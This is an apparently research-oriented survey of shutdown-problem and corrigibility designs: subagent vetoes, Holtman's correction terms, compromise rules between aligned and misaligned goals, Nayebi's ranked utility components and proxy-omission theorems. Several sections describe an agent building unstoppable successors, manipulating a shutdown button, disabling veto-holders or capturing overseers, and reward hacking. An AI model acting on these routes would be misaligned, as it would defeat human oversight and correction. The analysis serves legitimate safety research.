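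*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) examines how requiring everyone to agree can cause inefficient delay. Before each round, players can declare the smallest share they will accept, and each declaration becomes binding with some probability. If two subagents each demanded 60 per cent of the gains, and each demand independently had an even chance of binding, both would bind a quarter of the time and no deal would be possible. The bet on the button leaves the subagents less to negotiate, because each already expects full control in the second step, but they must still agree on the first action. A failed negotiation makes the agent less useful, and it also causes harm if the default is dangerous.

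### More presses and more instructions

A real operator might press the button at any time, so Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each possible time of the first press, and one for the case in which nobody ever presses the button. The subagent for time T maximises E[u2 | do(button unpressed before T and pressed at T)]. With a hundred possible times, the agent would need 101 subagents, each with a veto.

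The extra subagents help answer an objection about successors. A commenter imagines the two original subagents building a successor that checks the button once. The successor pursues u1 forever if nobody presses the button in the first round, and u2 otherwise. Each subagent is certain that the successor will pursue that subagent's own utility function, so both accept. If the first round passes without a press, the successor ignores every later press and may eventually destroy the button. The reply in the thread is that the two-step model includes only one chance to press the button and aims to make the agent respond to that one press. In the extended version, a subagent certain that the first press will come in the second round would expect the successor to ignore it. That subagent should therefore veto the plan, provided this outcome is worse than the default under u2.

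Wentworth and Lorell also suggest extending the method from a button to any channel through which people give instructions, with a subagent for each possible sequence of instructions. The number of vetoes then grows very fast, since ten yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 possible sequences. If each subagent independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing a given plan, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 1 in 30,000. A commenter who objects to the number of vetoes still thinks the design plausibly solves the shutdown problem, but doubts that it would work for requests such as building a fusion power plant or baking a chocolate cake.

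Another commenter replies that the vetoes would not be independent if the subagents differed only slightly. A subagent that expects a press at noon and one that expects it a second later would object to almost the same plans. This objection seems right for a button that someone can press at any moment, but less so for a power plant and a cake. The same commenter thinks that with continuous time the agent would probably lose its guarantee against manipulating people into pressing or not pressing the button.

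### Beliefs that lose bets

The subagents plan on assumptions that are often false. A commenter called jessicata points out that the agent will therefore bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with whether a human presses it, and will lose money to anyone who knows better. Suppose the operators press the button half the time, and an outsider offers to pay the agent 1 if it stays unpressed, provided the agent pays 90 if someone presses it. The work subagent expects a certain gain of 1, and the shutdown subagent has no objection if u2 puts no value on money. The agent loses 44.5 on average, and the outsider now has a reason to get the button pressed.

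A reply suggests adding a subagent that doesn't care what the agent does and bets on the agent's internal markets using an accurate model of the button. This should correct the agent's probabilities. But the new subagent's winnings would depend on the button, and it would know that the agent's actions can affect the button. The reply leaves open whether this would give the agent a reason to manipulate the button.

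Another commenter argues that losing such bets breaks one of MIRI's requirements, that making an agent easy to shut down shouldn't make it act on false beliefs. MIRI had tried to get the right behaviour by changing the utility function instead. One defence is that the subagents use the do-operator for planning, as any agent does when it chooses actions by their causal effects, and this need not change what they believe. But the agent would still lose money if its planner never used its accurate beliefs.

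The thread also considers what happens if the subagents' contracts turn them into a single maximiser. The probability it appears to assign to a button press would then mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power, not the evidence. In the table, an agent that gave u2 less than one twelfth of the total weight would prefer the unstoppable successor to the harmless stoppable one. Giving the work subagent most of the bargaining power is therefore safe only if the shutdown subagent keeps its veto after the bargaining.

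### Holtman's alternative

A commenter asks why the design is needed, since Holtman had published a solution to MIRI's version of the problem in 2019. Holtman's agent has two reward functions instead of two subagents, one for normal operation and one for after the button is pressed, with correction terms meant to remove its reasons to resist shutdown. Before the press, it acts as if it will pursue the normal reward indefinitely. Afterwards, it pursues the shutdown reward.

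A sceptic in the thread objects that an agent expecting to pursue the normal reward forever has no reason to build successors that stop. Holtman's defender replies that the unmodified agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable successors, and that a modified version builds stoppable ones, as Holtman's simulation shows. The sceptic thinks the unmodified agent would prefer an unstoppable successor, but is less sure about the modified one.

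They agree on a small test with cars. The agent starts by building one of two machines and makes no further choices. One machine produces a petrol car at every step forever. The other does the same until someone presses the button, then switches to electric cars. Suppose there are ten steps, someone presses the button halfway through, and the normal reward counts petrol cars. A plain count gives the machine that ignores the button 10 and the obedient machine 5, as the sceptic expects. But if the correction term credits the agent, when someone presses the button, with the five petrol cars it would otherwise have made, both machines score 10 and the agent is indifferent. Whether the agent prefers one machine therefore depends on exactly what the correction term cancels, and the exchange ends before anyone does the calculation.

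The sceptic also complains that Holtman's model assumes the agent can observe everything at every step, and that Holtman adds a new patch for each new failure. Holtman's defender accepts part of the second complaint, because some of the patches add a constant to the agent's reward, and no finite constant would be large enough if another agent could offer an unlimited bribe.

### The incentive to disable a veto-holder

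A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* noticed that each subagent has a motive to get rid of the other, and added that the balance between them might not last if one became much smarter than the other.

In the table, if the harmless stoppable successor were the best plan to pass, the work subagent would gain 1 by removing the shutdown subagent. It would get 9 with the veto in place and 10 without it, because it could then build the unstoppable successor. In general, the proposer's gain from disabling a veto-holder equals the amount by which the veto lowers the proposer's score, so the proposer gains more by removing a more restrictive veto. An ordinary proposal to remove the veto-holder would face the same veto, so the proposer would have to act outside the agreed procedure.

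*The Veto Variable* makes a similar argument about human overseers. If an agent treats its goal as settled and expects to lose something from an override, it does better when an override is less likely. A 5 per cent chance of losing 40 points lowers its expected score by 2 points, whatever its goal is. This gives the agent an incentive to act only if it can weaken the veto in a way that gains it more than it loses. It could do so without attacking anyone, for example by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge.

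The do-operator removes part of this incentive. The work subagent plans as if nobody will press the button, so it doesn't expect the human veto to interfere with its plans. But it does expect the shutdown subagent to block some of them, so it still has a reason to get rid of that subagent's veto.

Caring about people's welfare doesn't remove the incentive either. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a correctly specified welfare goal would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it might still gain by capturing the few people who can override it. If 100 overseers hold the veto in a population of a million, and everyone's welfare counts equally, then destroying all of the overseers' welfare would reduce the total by only 0.01 per cent. The agent would gain from capture if it could then produce more extra welfare than that, after any other losses. The calculation assumes that the harm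 stays with the overseers, that the agent sees no value in being corrected, and that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare. *The Veto Variable* stipulates the last of these without evidence. The deterrent would be weaker still inside Wentworth and Lorell's agent, because u1 need not give the shutdown subagent's welfare any weight.

The argument has an exception for agents that are uncertain about their goals. Under some conditions on the agent's beliefs and the humans' rationality, such an agent prefers to keep the veto because an override is evidence about what it should be doing. The work subagent is certain of u1, so the exception doesn't apply to it. The argument also excludes agents with incomplete preferences. A committee as a whole has incomplete preferences, but each member still has a complete utility function and a reason to want the others' vetoes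 gone.

### When a stop command limits harm

Even an agent that always obeys the button can harm people who don't press it in time. A commenter on the proposal mentions a paper, written with Ryan Carey, that formalises similar ideas. Carey and his co-author identify conditions under which a stop command protects the user. The agent must be obedient, stopping whenever the human tells it to. It must also ensure that the human is vigilant, giving the order whenever letting the agent continue would leave the user worse off than a harmless baseline. And it must be cautious enough that stopping leaves the user at least as well off as that baseline.

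Let U be the user's utility, with the baseline at 0. If the human orders a stop, the agent obeys, and caution makes the expected value of U at least 0. If the human doesn't, vigilance means that the expected value of continuing was at least 0. The expected value of U overall therefore can't be negative. This bounds only the average, so a particular run can still go badly, and it covers only harm that lowers U. Conversely, Carey and his co-author prove that if an agent isn't obedient or doesn't ensure vigilance, there is some utility function the user might have for which the agent is neither beneficial nor better than being shut down.

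The button bet is aimed at obedience. It doesn't directly protect vigilance, because neither subagent gains by keeping the operators healthy, informed or near the button. Caution depends on whether u2 describes a safe shutdown and on what the agent has done before anyone presses the button. The successor in the last row of the table can fail at both vigilance and caution. It may injure the people who would have noticed the problem, and stopping it afterwards wouldn't undo their injuries.

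Rare oversights can matter when the possible loss is large. If the operators overlook a harmful plan 1 per cent of the time and the plan would lose the user 1,000 points, the expected loss is 10 points even if the agent obeys every command. A commenter asks about a shutdown timer, proposed by the researcher known as davidad, which would not depend on anyone noticing the harm. According to the reply, a timer is probably simpler if all anyone wants is something like a shutdown button, though it would still need a shutdown goal that works. A timer would also not prevent harm that happens before it runs out.

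## Compromise rules between aligned and misaligned goals

A veto blocks plans that score below the default, but the proposer can still choose whichever passing plan scores highest on its own goal. A compromise rule removes that choice by scoring every available plan on both goals and combining the two scores with a fixed formula. Designers might use one if training has left an agent with a mixture of goals, or if they suspect that one of its goals is misaligned but can't tell which. The harm the misaligned goal can do depends on the formula, and sometimes on the units used to score each goal.

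### Four rules applied to the same plans

Let A(a) be the utility of plan a under the aligned goal, M(a) its utility under the misaligned goal, and d the default action. The four rules are:

- Weighted sum: choose the plan with the highest (1 − w)A(a) + wM(a), where w is the weight on the misaligned goal.
- Maximin: choose the plan with the highest min(A(a), M(a)), which makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible.
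- Nash bargaining: among plans where neither goal does worse than under the default, choose the one with the highest (A(a) − A(d)) × (M(a) − M(d)), the product of the gains.
- Strict ranking: choose the plan with the highest A(a), and use M(a) only to break ties.

| Plan | A | M | Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | Weighted sum, w = 0.05 | Lower score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
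| Extreme | −100 | 1000 | 10 | −45 | −100 | excluded |
| Moderate | 5 | 50 | 9.5 | 7.25 | 5 | 250 |
| Careful | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.55 | 1 | 10 |

The weighted sum picks the extreme plan even when the misaligned goal has only 10% of the total weight, but picks the careful plan at 5%. Maximin and Nash bargaining pick the moderate plan, and strict ranking picks the careful one.

The weighted sum picks the moderate plan only if w is between about 0.093 and 0.0995. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) explain why such rules tend to skip compromises. The paper is about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, but the same geometry applies here. If you plot each plan with one goal on each axis, plans with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. The winner is the first plan this line touches as it slides inward from beyond all the plans, and that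 plan is usually extreme on one of the goals.

Maximin and Nash bargaining can also do better than a plain veto. Suppose the proposer finds a fifth plan that scores (0.1, 90). That plan would pass a veto, but its lower score is only 0.1 and its product of gains is 9, so both compromise rules would still select the moderate plan.

The result of Nash bargaining still depends on the default. If doing nothing scored −110 on the aligned goal instead of 0, the extreme plan would count as a gain of 10. The product of its gains would be 10,000, against 5,750 for the moderate plan and 120 for the careful one, so the rule would select the extreme plan. Strict ranking doesn't depend on the default, but it lets the misaligned goal settle any tie on the aligned goal. If A recorded only whether a plan was acceptable, the moderate and careful plans would tie, and M would settle the tie in favour of the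 moderate one.

### Units and upper limits

Utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying every value of M by 10 leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the weighted sum. At w = 0.05, the extreme plan now scores 405, the moderate plan 29.75 and the careful plan 10. A small weight therefore can't be interpreted until the scale is fixed.

The change of units doesn't affect Nash bargaining or strict ranking. It multiplies every Nash product by 10, so their order stays the same, and strict ranking never compares the two scales. It does affect maximin, which picks the plan whose lower score is highest. The careful plan now scores (10, 10) and the moderate one (5, 500), so maximin switches to the careful plan. Surprisingly, larger numbers for the misaligned goal have moved the choice towards the aligned goal.

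Even with a fixed scale, a small weight protects the aligned goal only if M has an upper limit. The weighted sum never picks a plan that scores below the default. With the default at (0, 0), any plan it picks must satisfy

A(a) ≥ −wM(a)/(1 − w).

If M can't exceed 1,000, a weight of 0.05 on M keeps A above about −53. Keeping the loss in A to 1 requires a weight of at most 1/1,001. If M has no upper limit, no positive weight limits the loss, because a plan with a high enough M can outweigh any damage to A.

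Designers could rescale each goal so that its worst available plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. At w = 0.1 this works well on the original four plans, with the careful plan scoring 0.90, the moderate plan 0.86 and the extreme plan 0.10. But a proposer that controls which plans are available could add a decoy scoring (−100,000, 0). Rescaling the aligned goal to include the decoy would almost eliminate the gap between the careful and extreme plans on that goal, so the extreme plan would score 0.999 overall and the careful plan 0.900. Newberry and Ord warn that rescaling methods can violate the principle that adding an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice among the others. This weakness is practical as well as theoretical for an agent whose misaligned part supplies the options.

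Like vetoes, all four rules can allow harm that A leaves out. Suppose another plan scores (11, 60) and causes 500 units of damage that A doesn't count. It wins under strict ranking because 11 is greater than 10. It also has the highest minimum score, the highest product and the highest weighted sum at either weight, so the other three rules choose it too.

### A parliament of goals

Another way to avoid comparing units is to give each goal a number of votes. Bostrom (2009) described a "parliamentary model" for people unsure which moral theory is true, and Newberry and Ord worked it out in more detail. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate compromises and then vote.

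Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority, because the minority's favourite might otherwise win. In their example, a diner called Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who forbid pork. Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on the curry. Only the 10 delegates who count all animals rank it first on welfare grounds, but none of the others strongly object.

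The number of seats limits a minority's power. A theory that assigns higher stakes can gain influence over a weighted sum, but it can't gain delegates that way. Multiplying M by 10 also changes nothing, because each delegate compares options only by its own theory.

However, a misaligned minority can have a lot of influence. Suppose 47 of 1,000 delegates represent the misaligned goal in the four-plan example. Without a deal, those 47 vote for the extreme plan and the others vote for the careful one. The resulting lottery is worth 4.83 to the aligned delegates and 47.95 to the misaligned ones. Both sides prefer the moderate plan, which gives them 5 and 50 respectively. Fewer than 5 per cent of the delegates have therefore moved the parliament from the careful plan to the moderate one and halved the aligned score.

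Misaligned delegates need fewer seats to do this if their threat is worse. If the extreme plan scored −10,000 on the aligned goal, one misaligned delegate in 1,000 would be enough, because a 0.1 per cent chance of that plan would lower the aligned side's expected score by 10 points and cancel its whole gain from the careful plan. This resembles a subagent's threat to use its veto, except that the delegate's power depends on how terrible a plan it can find, and a capable proposer may be very good at that.

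To stop an option with very little support from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, when the option with the most votes actually wins. They note that real politicians would work this out over time, whereas delegates in a thought experiment can be ignorant of it. The subagents in an AI might be more like the politicians. If the misaligned delegates exposed the pretence, the aligned majority could ignore them and choose the careful plan. Newberry and Ord would regard this as tyranny of the majority, since any of the theories their delegates represent might be true. Designers who know a goal is misaligned would want exactly this outcome, but it protects them only while the aligned goal has more seats.

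The parliament also has trouble with sequences of decisions. Suppose three equal groups rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that deciding each question separately can produce a series of choices that every delegate likes less than another available series. Settling every question at once would avoid this, but would be too complex in practice. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) instead treats the parliament as a problem in bargaining theory, the field Nash's rule comes from.

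### Five ranked components

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn ranked goals into a safety guarantee. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent plays a game in which it can act immediately and disable its off-switch, shut itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop its proposed action. Neither the agent nor the human sees the full state of the world. The agent's utility has five components, ranked by priority.

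| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
| 2. Switch access | Minus the change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4. Low impact | Minus the average change in a chosen list of auxiliary rewards |
| 5. Task reward | Any value from −B to B |

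Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, which is another term for strict ranking. In fact it is a weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ far enough apart to produce the same choices. Let c be the size of the smallest penalty that the fourth component can give. The weights must satisfy:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

If B and c are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions. If B is actually 2, the same weights break the first and third conditions. So the ranking depends on the task reward being bounded and on someone knowing the bound, as in the simpler weighted sum. If the fourth component can give penalties as small as 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times Bα₅.

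Nayebi's first theorem shows that, in a single round, an agent with the best possible policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact penalty at zero and pursues the task within those limits. The proof replaces any action taken without approval with waiting. Each replacement gains at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, even if the agent loses as much as possible on the other components. With the example weights, this minimum gain is 1. Similar replacements rule out lies and nonzero impact penalties.

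The second theorem allows for mistakes. Call the number in the last paragraph Δ₁, and let Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ be the matching margins for lying and for impact. The chance that the agent fails in any of these ways is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error).

The planning error is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The model error is the largest gap between the learned utility and the true one. The example weights give margins of 1, 3 and 1, so if both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 12 per cent. If Carey and his co-author's conditions of vigilance and caution also hold, the expected task utility can't fall below about −0.12.

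The theorem requires the model error to be small on every possible history, although Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. This requirement is demanding because a learned model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual cases, and a strong search tends to find those cases.

### What happens over many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to T rounds, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. The agent can also create further agents, but Nayebi stipulates that they inherit its five components. If the agent has no planning or model error, its chance of failure is still zero. Otherwise the bound multiplies the error by

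1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, this factor is 168,421. The bound grows so fast because a failure in a late round reduces the agent's discounted reward very little, so the agent could fail often in that round with only a small error in its total score.

The theorem can't handle a discount much higher than 0.05. Each margin has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round, so that the benefit of behaving well now outweighs anything that might happen later. Nayebi claims that the weights alone can achieve this for γ up to one third in the best case. The ranking makes that impossible, because the third margin is smaller than α₄, while the largest possible reward is more than 4α₄, since the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition therefore fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more. At γ = 1/9, a reward three rounds away is worth less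 than one seven-hundredth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for higher values of γ, but clipping the task reward alone wouldn't help, because the task reward plays no part in this calculation.

The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. The first concerns a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If the agent never fails, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T), which is 99.6 per cent for a λ of 0.9 and 100 rounds. The second is that people do at least as well as if they had shut the agent down at the start. Nayebi notes that this bound is useful only if the worst expected task utility without a failure is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, every round would have to go perfectly, and the formula would then allow no error.

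The single-round result is more useful, but it depends on the human. Nayebi gives an example in which an approved action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, so the agent does harm every time even though it is perfectly corrigible.

### What the low-impact component covers

The fourth component penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a list of auxiliary rewards, an idea that Nayebi takes from earlier work on impact penalties. With k rewards on the list, the penalty is

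(1/k) × the sum of |expected reward before − expected reward after|.

If the list contains only a working off-switch and a stable power supply, the penalty for cutting the power is at most half a point. Poisoning a river carries no penalty unless it also affects the switch or the power. Adding river quality to the list would fix that example, but each new item reduces the weight of the others. With 100 items, the penalty for completely destroying one is only 0.01.

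Nayebi says that the proofs need no specific choice of auxiliary rewards. This is true because they show only that the penalty is zero, and a zero penalty doesn't rule out changes to things outside the list. The proof also replaces any message that leads to impact with a truthful one that leads to none, so it assumes that such a message exists. It may not exist if the task the human approves must itself change something on the list, as most useful work would if the list were long enough.

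### Checking whether an agent is safe

Nayebi also shows that people can't, in general, verify that an agent is safe after an attacker has changed it. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program and does something forbidden if it ever stops. A method that could always tell whether an agent will misbehave could therefore tell whether any program will stop, and Turing proved that no method can do this. The problem remains even when the checker can consult the records of existing oversight protocols, such as debates between AIs. The result rules out a test that works for every agent over unlimited time, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular, well-understood agent is safe.

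When the number of steps is fixed, a checker can run the agent many times. Nayebi proves that such a check can be fast and needn't reveal the agent's weights or users' data. The definition of safety requires the agent's chance of misbehaving to be zero, but the test in the proof passes an agent if its estimated chance is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass.

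### Whether trained agents keep goals in balance

A formula protects an aligned goal only if the trained agent follows it. In 2022, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas looked for formulas that make balancing goals easier to learn than strict ranking does. Ranked systems with a safety threshold had sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high. Their preferred alternative, SFELLA, is a soft version of maximin. It replaces a positive score x with ln(x + 1) and a negative one with 1 − e^(−x), then adds the results. Each further gain therefore adds less to the total, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size.

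Of the four plans, SFELLA scores the moderate one 5.7, the careful one 3.1 and the extreme one a huge negative number. But the ranking still depends on the units. If the aligned goal's unit were 100 times larger, the extreme plan would score −1 on that goal, and SFELLA would choose it with a total of 5.2. In simple simulated environments, Smith and colleagues found that SFELLA avoided some of the problems of thresholds and was more responsive to gains than an earlier soft-maximin formula. In a foraging task with a new resource that didn't run out, SFELLA collected more of that resource while giving up very little of the old one.

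In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) later tested whether language models keep several objectives in balance when told to. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through ten trials of 100 steps on each of several tasks. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets while both drifted at random. In another, it divided up to ten units per step between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource was worth less the more of it the model already had. After every step, the model saw its current totals and a reward that correctly reflected these rules.

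Both models could usually keep a single quantity near its target, but they often failed with two, typically after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding larger and larger amounts of a quantity that was already 309 away from its target. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and it finished 10,978 away. In one run of the resource task, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the first resource from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 of the first resource and 154 of the second. A hint about balance helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with the hint at 125 and 1,105.

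Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have combined the models' objectives as a weighted sum. With equal weights and no diminishing returns, splitting ten units 10 and 0 between two resources scores the same as splitting them 5 and 5. If the value of each resource is instead the square root of its amount, the even split is best, scoring 4.47 against 3.16 for 10 and 0. They also suggest that the models copied their own recent actions, in which case the way training combined objectives might have little to do with the failures. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, mentions one occasion when a model neglected both objectives, which fits copying better than a preference for one of them.

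The published runs were chosen to illustrate failures and don't include total scores. Some trials went well to the end, and much more capable models have since replaced the two tested. Neither objective was misaligned. But both models were shown the correct reward at every step and still stopped following the rule.

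## A constraint that leaves out some of what people value

Every veto and compromise rule discussed so far allows damage that its utility functions leave out. The earlier examples used invented figures for this damage, 50 or 500 units. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) work out how large it can get when the things an agent ignores compete for resources with the things it counts. Under their conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

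### A proxy that mentions only some attributes

In the model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Both functions are continuous. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

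The agent's proxy counts only J of the L attributes. The agent starts from the present state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only other assumption about its route is that it eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraints allow.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value its ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the sum of their squares is capped at 100. The designers' proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

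Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in that order, with a utility of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and utility reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the agent can still raise the proxy, so it continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1 and people are worse off than at the start.

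### What the theorem proves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If community well-being were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it would not yet have settled. They note that this need not be bad, since life with these attributes at their minimum may be tolerable.

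Their main theorem concerns how bad the result can be. Its condition applies to the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint, ignoring floors, and have a utility of at least u. This set must be compact for every utility level u. A compact set is closed, so it includes its own edge, and bounded, so going far enough in any direction leaves it. Here, boundedness means that a large enough change to the world either violates the cost constraint or pushes utility below u.

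This condition holds exactly when leaving out an attribute can do arbitrarily large harm. That is, for every utility level u, every proxy that omits something and every attribute it omits, there is a number B such that, if the attribute's floor is below B, fully optimising the proxy leaves people with utility of at most u.

The proof that compactness leads to this result is short. Compactness guarantees that the set of feasible states with utility of at least u contains one with the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the agent can give up a little of the omitted attribute to increase an attribute included in the proxy. This raises the proxy score because the omitted attribute isn't part of it, and the new state is feasible if the floor is low enough. The highest proxy scores therefore occur only at utilities below u, and an agent that keeps improving the proxy must eventually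 go there. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set isn't compact for some u, there is a proxy that an agent can fully optimise while utility keeps returning to u or above.

The theorem proves that loss is unbounded in the sense that for any loss, however large, there is a floor low enough to allow it. In any one world with fixed floors, loss is still limited, because utility can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. A single omitted attribute with a low enough floor is enough to allow the loss, and the agent ends up in the same place whichever optimisation method it uses.

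### Three attributes that share 30 units

Suppose utility is ln(s1) + ln(s2) + ln(s3) and the three attributes share a total of 30 units. The logarithm makes each extra unit of an attribute worth less than the last, and running out of any attribute very bad. The best split is 10 each, and the world starts there. The proxy includes only ln(s1) + ln(s2), and s3 cannot physically fall below 0.01.

| s3 | s1 and s2, each | Proxy | True utility |
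|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 4.70 | 6.90 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 | 5.41 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 14.995 | 5.42 | 0.81 |

The agent goes to the last row. Its final move, from 0.1 to 0.01, raises the proxy by 0.006 and lowers people's utility by 2.3. With a floor of one millionth, utility would end at −8.4, and the loss grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

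The loss grows slowly, though, because each further unit requires s3 to shrink by a factor of about 2.7. Utility would reach −100 only with a floor of around 10⁻⁴⁶. If people's utility contained −1/s3 instead of ln(s3), a floor of 0.01 would lower their utility by about 100. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on how steeply utility falls near the floor, which it doesn't specify.

Strictly, the theorem requires a utility function defined for all real numbers, and the logarithm is undefined at zero and below. Measuring each attribute by its logarithm solves this. If x1 = ln(s1) and so on, utility is x1 + x2 + x3 and the cost function is e^x1 + e^x2 + e^x3 − 30. Under the constraint, no x can exceed ln(30). If utility is at least u, no x can be below u − 2 ln(30) either, so the set of allowed states with at least that utility is compact.

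A veto-holder that considers only s1 and s2 would approve every step, because both rise each time and so the veto inequality always holds. A floor of 9 on s3 would stop the agent in the second row, where utility is 6.90. That floor is also a partial constraint, since it puts no limit on s1 or s2, but it covers the one attribute that the proxy leaves out.

Watching the first few steps would give little warning, because near the best split the loss grows roughly with the square of the amount moved. Moving the first tenth of a unit out of s3 loses people less than 0.0001, and moving the first whole unit loses them 0.008.

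A worse starting point is even more misleading. At (5, 5, 20), utility is 6.21, and the first ten units the agent takes from s3 raise it to 6.91. A trial that ended there would look like a complete success. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but the proxy becomes unreliable once optimisation reaches outputs unlike those for which it worked.

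### When leaving something out does little harm

The theorem depends on attributes competing for resources. If s1 and s2 shared 20 units and s3 had a separate budget of 10, taking from s3 would free nothing for s1 or s2, so the agent would gain nothing by it. But the agent would have no reason to protect s3, so s3 could still fall by accident.

An attribute can be safe to omit from the proxy even if it competes with one the proxy counts. Neth (2026) gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Two attributes, x and y, share 5 units, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Moving a unit from x to y raises true utility by 1, so optimising the proxy also maximises true utility, however low the floor on x. The compactness condition fails here because the agent can keep trading x for y forever without running out of resources or lowering utility.

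High floors can also prevent harm. In another of Neth's examples, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute is below zero. True utility is x + y, and the proxy counts only x. The agent ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but if it started at (2, 2), utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether a proxy does harm in the actual world, only that it would if the floors were low enough.

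In the logarithm example, a floor of 9 on all three attributes would keep utility at 6.59 or above whatever proxy the agent optimised, even if it wasted resources. But designers would already need a complete list of what people value to set a suitable floor for every attribute.

If utility has a lower limit, the loss is limited too, but leaving out something people value can still do harm. Neth points out that a utility function with a lower limit always fails the compactness condition, yet the agent may act exactly as it would without the limit. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) puts every utility between 0 and 1 without changing which states people prefer. The agent still ends at y = 0, and people still prefer (3, 3). A loss of at most 1 can still be catastrophic if 0 represents the end of everything people care about.

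Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. If the condition holds and the agent settles on a final state, people must end up worse off than they started. The condition needs only a ranking of states, so it works for utilities with a lower limit. However, the size of the loss can't be inferred from it. In the logarithm example, the condition holds with a floor of 0.01 on s3, where people lose 6.1, and also with a floor of 9, where they lose 0.008.

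### Holding the rest fixed or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, one of which is to forbid the agent to change any attribute the proxy omits. The proxy is then the true utility function with the omitted attributes held at their present values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. From (4, 16, 10), with s3 fixed, the agent would even out s1 and s2 and raise utility from 6.46 to 6.91. From (5, 5, 20), it could not raise utility, because that would require taking from s3.

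The agent must hold fixed the things its designers failed to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding any effect on a large and unknown set of attributes is fundamentally hard. Nayebi's low-impact penalty has the same problem, since it covers only the auxiliary rewards on its list.

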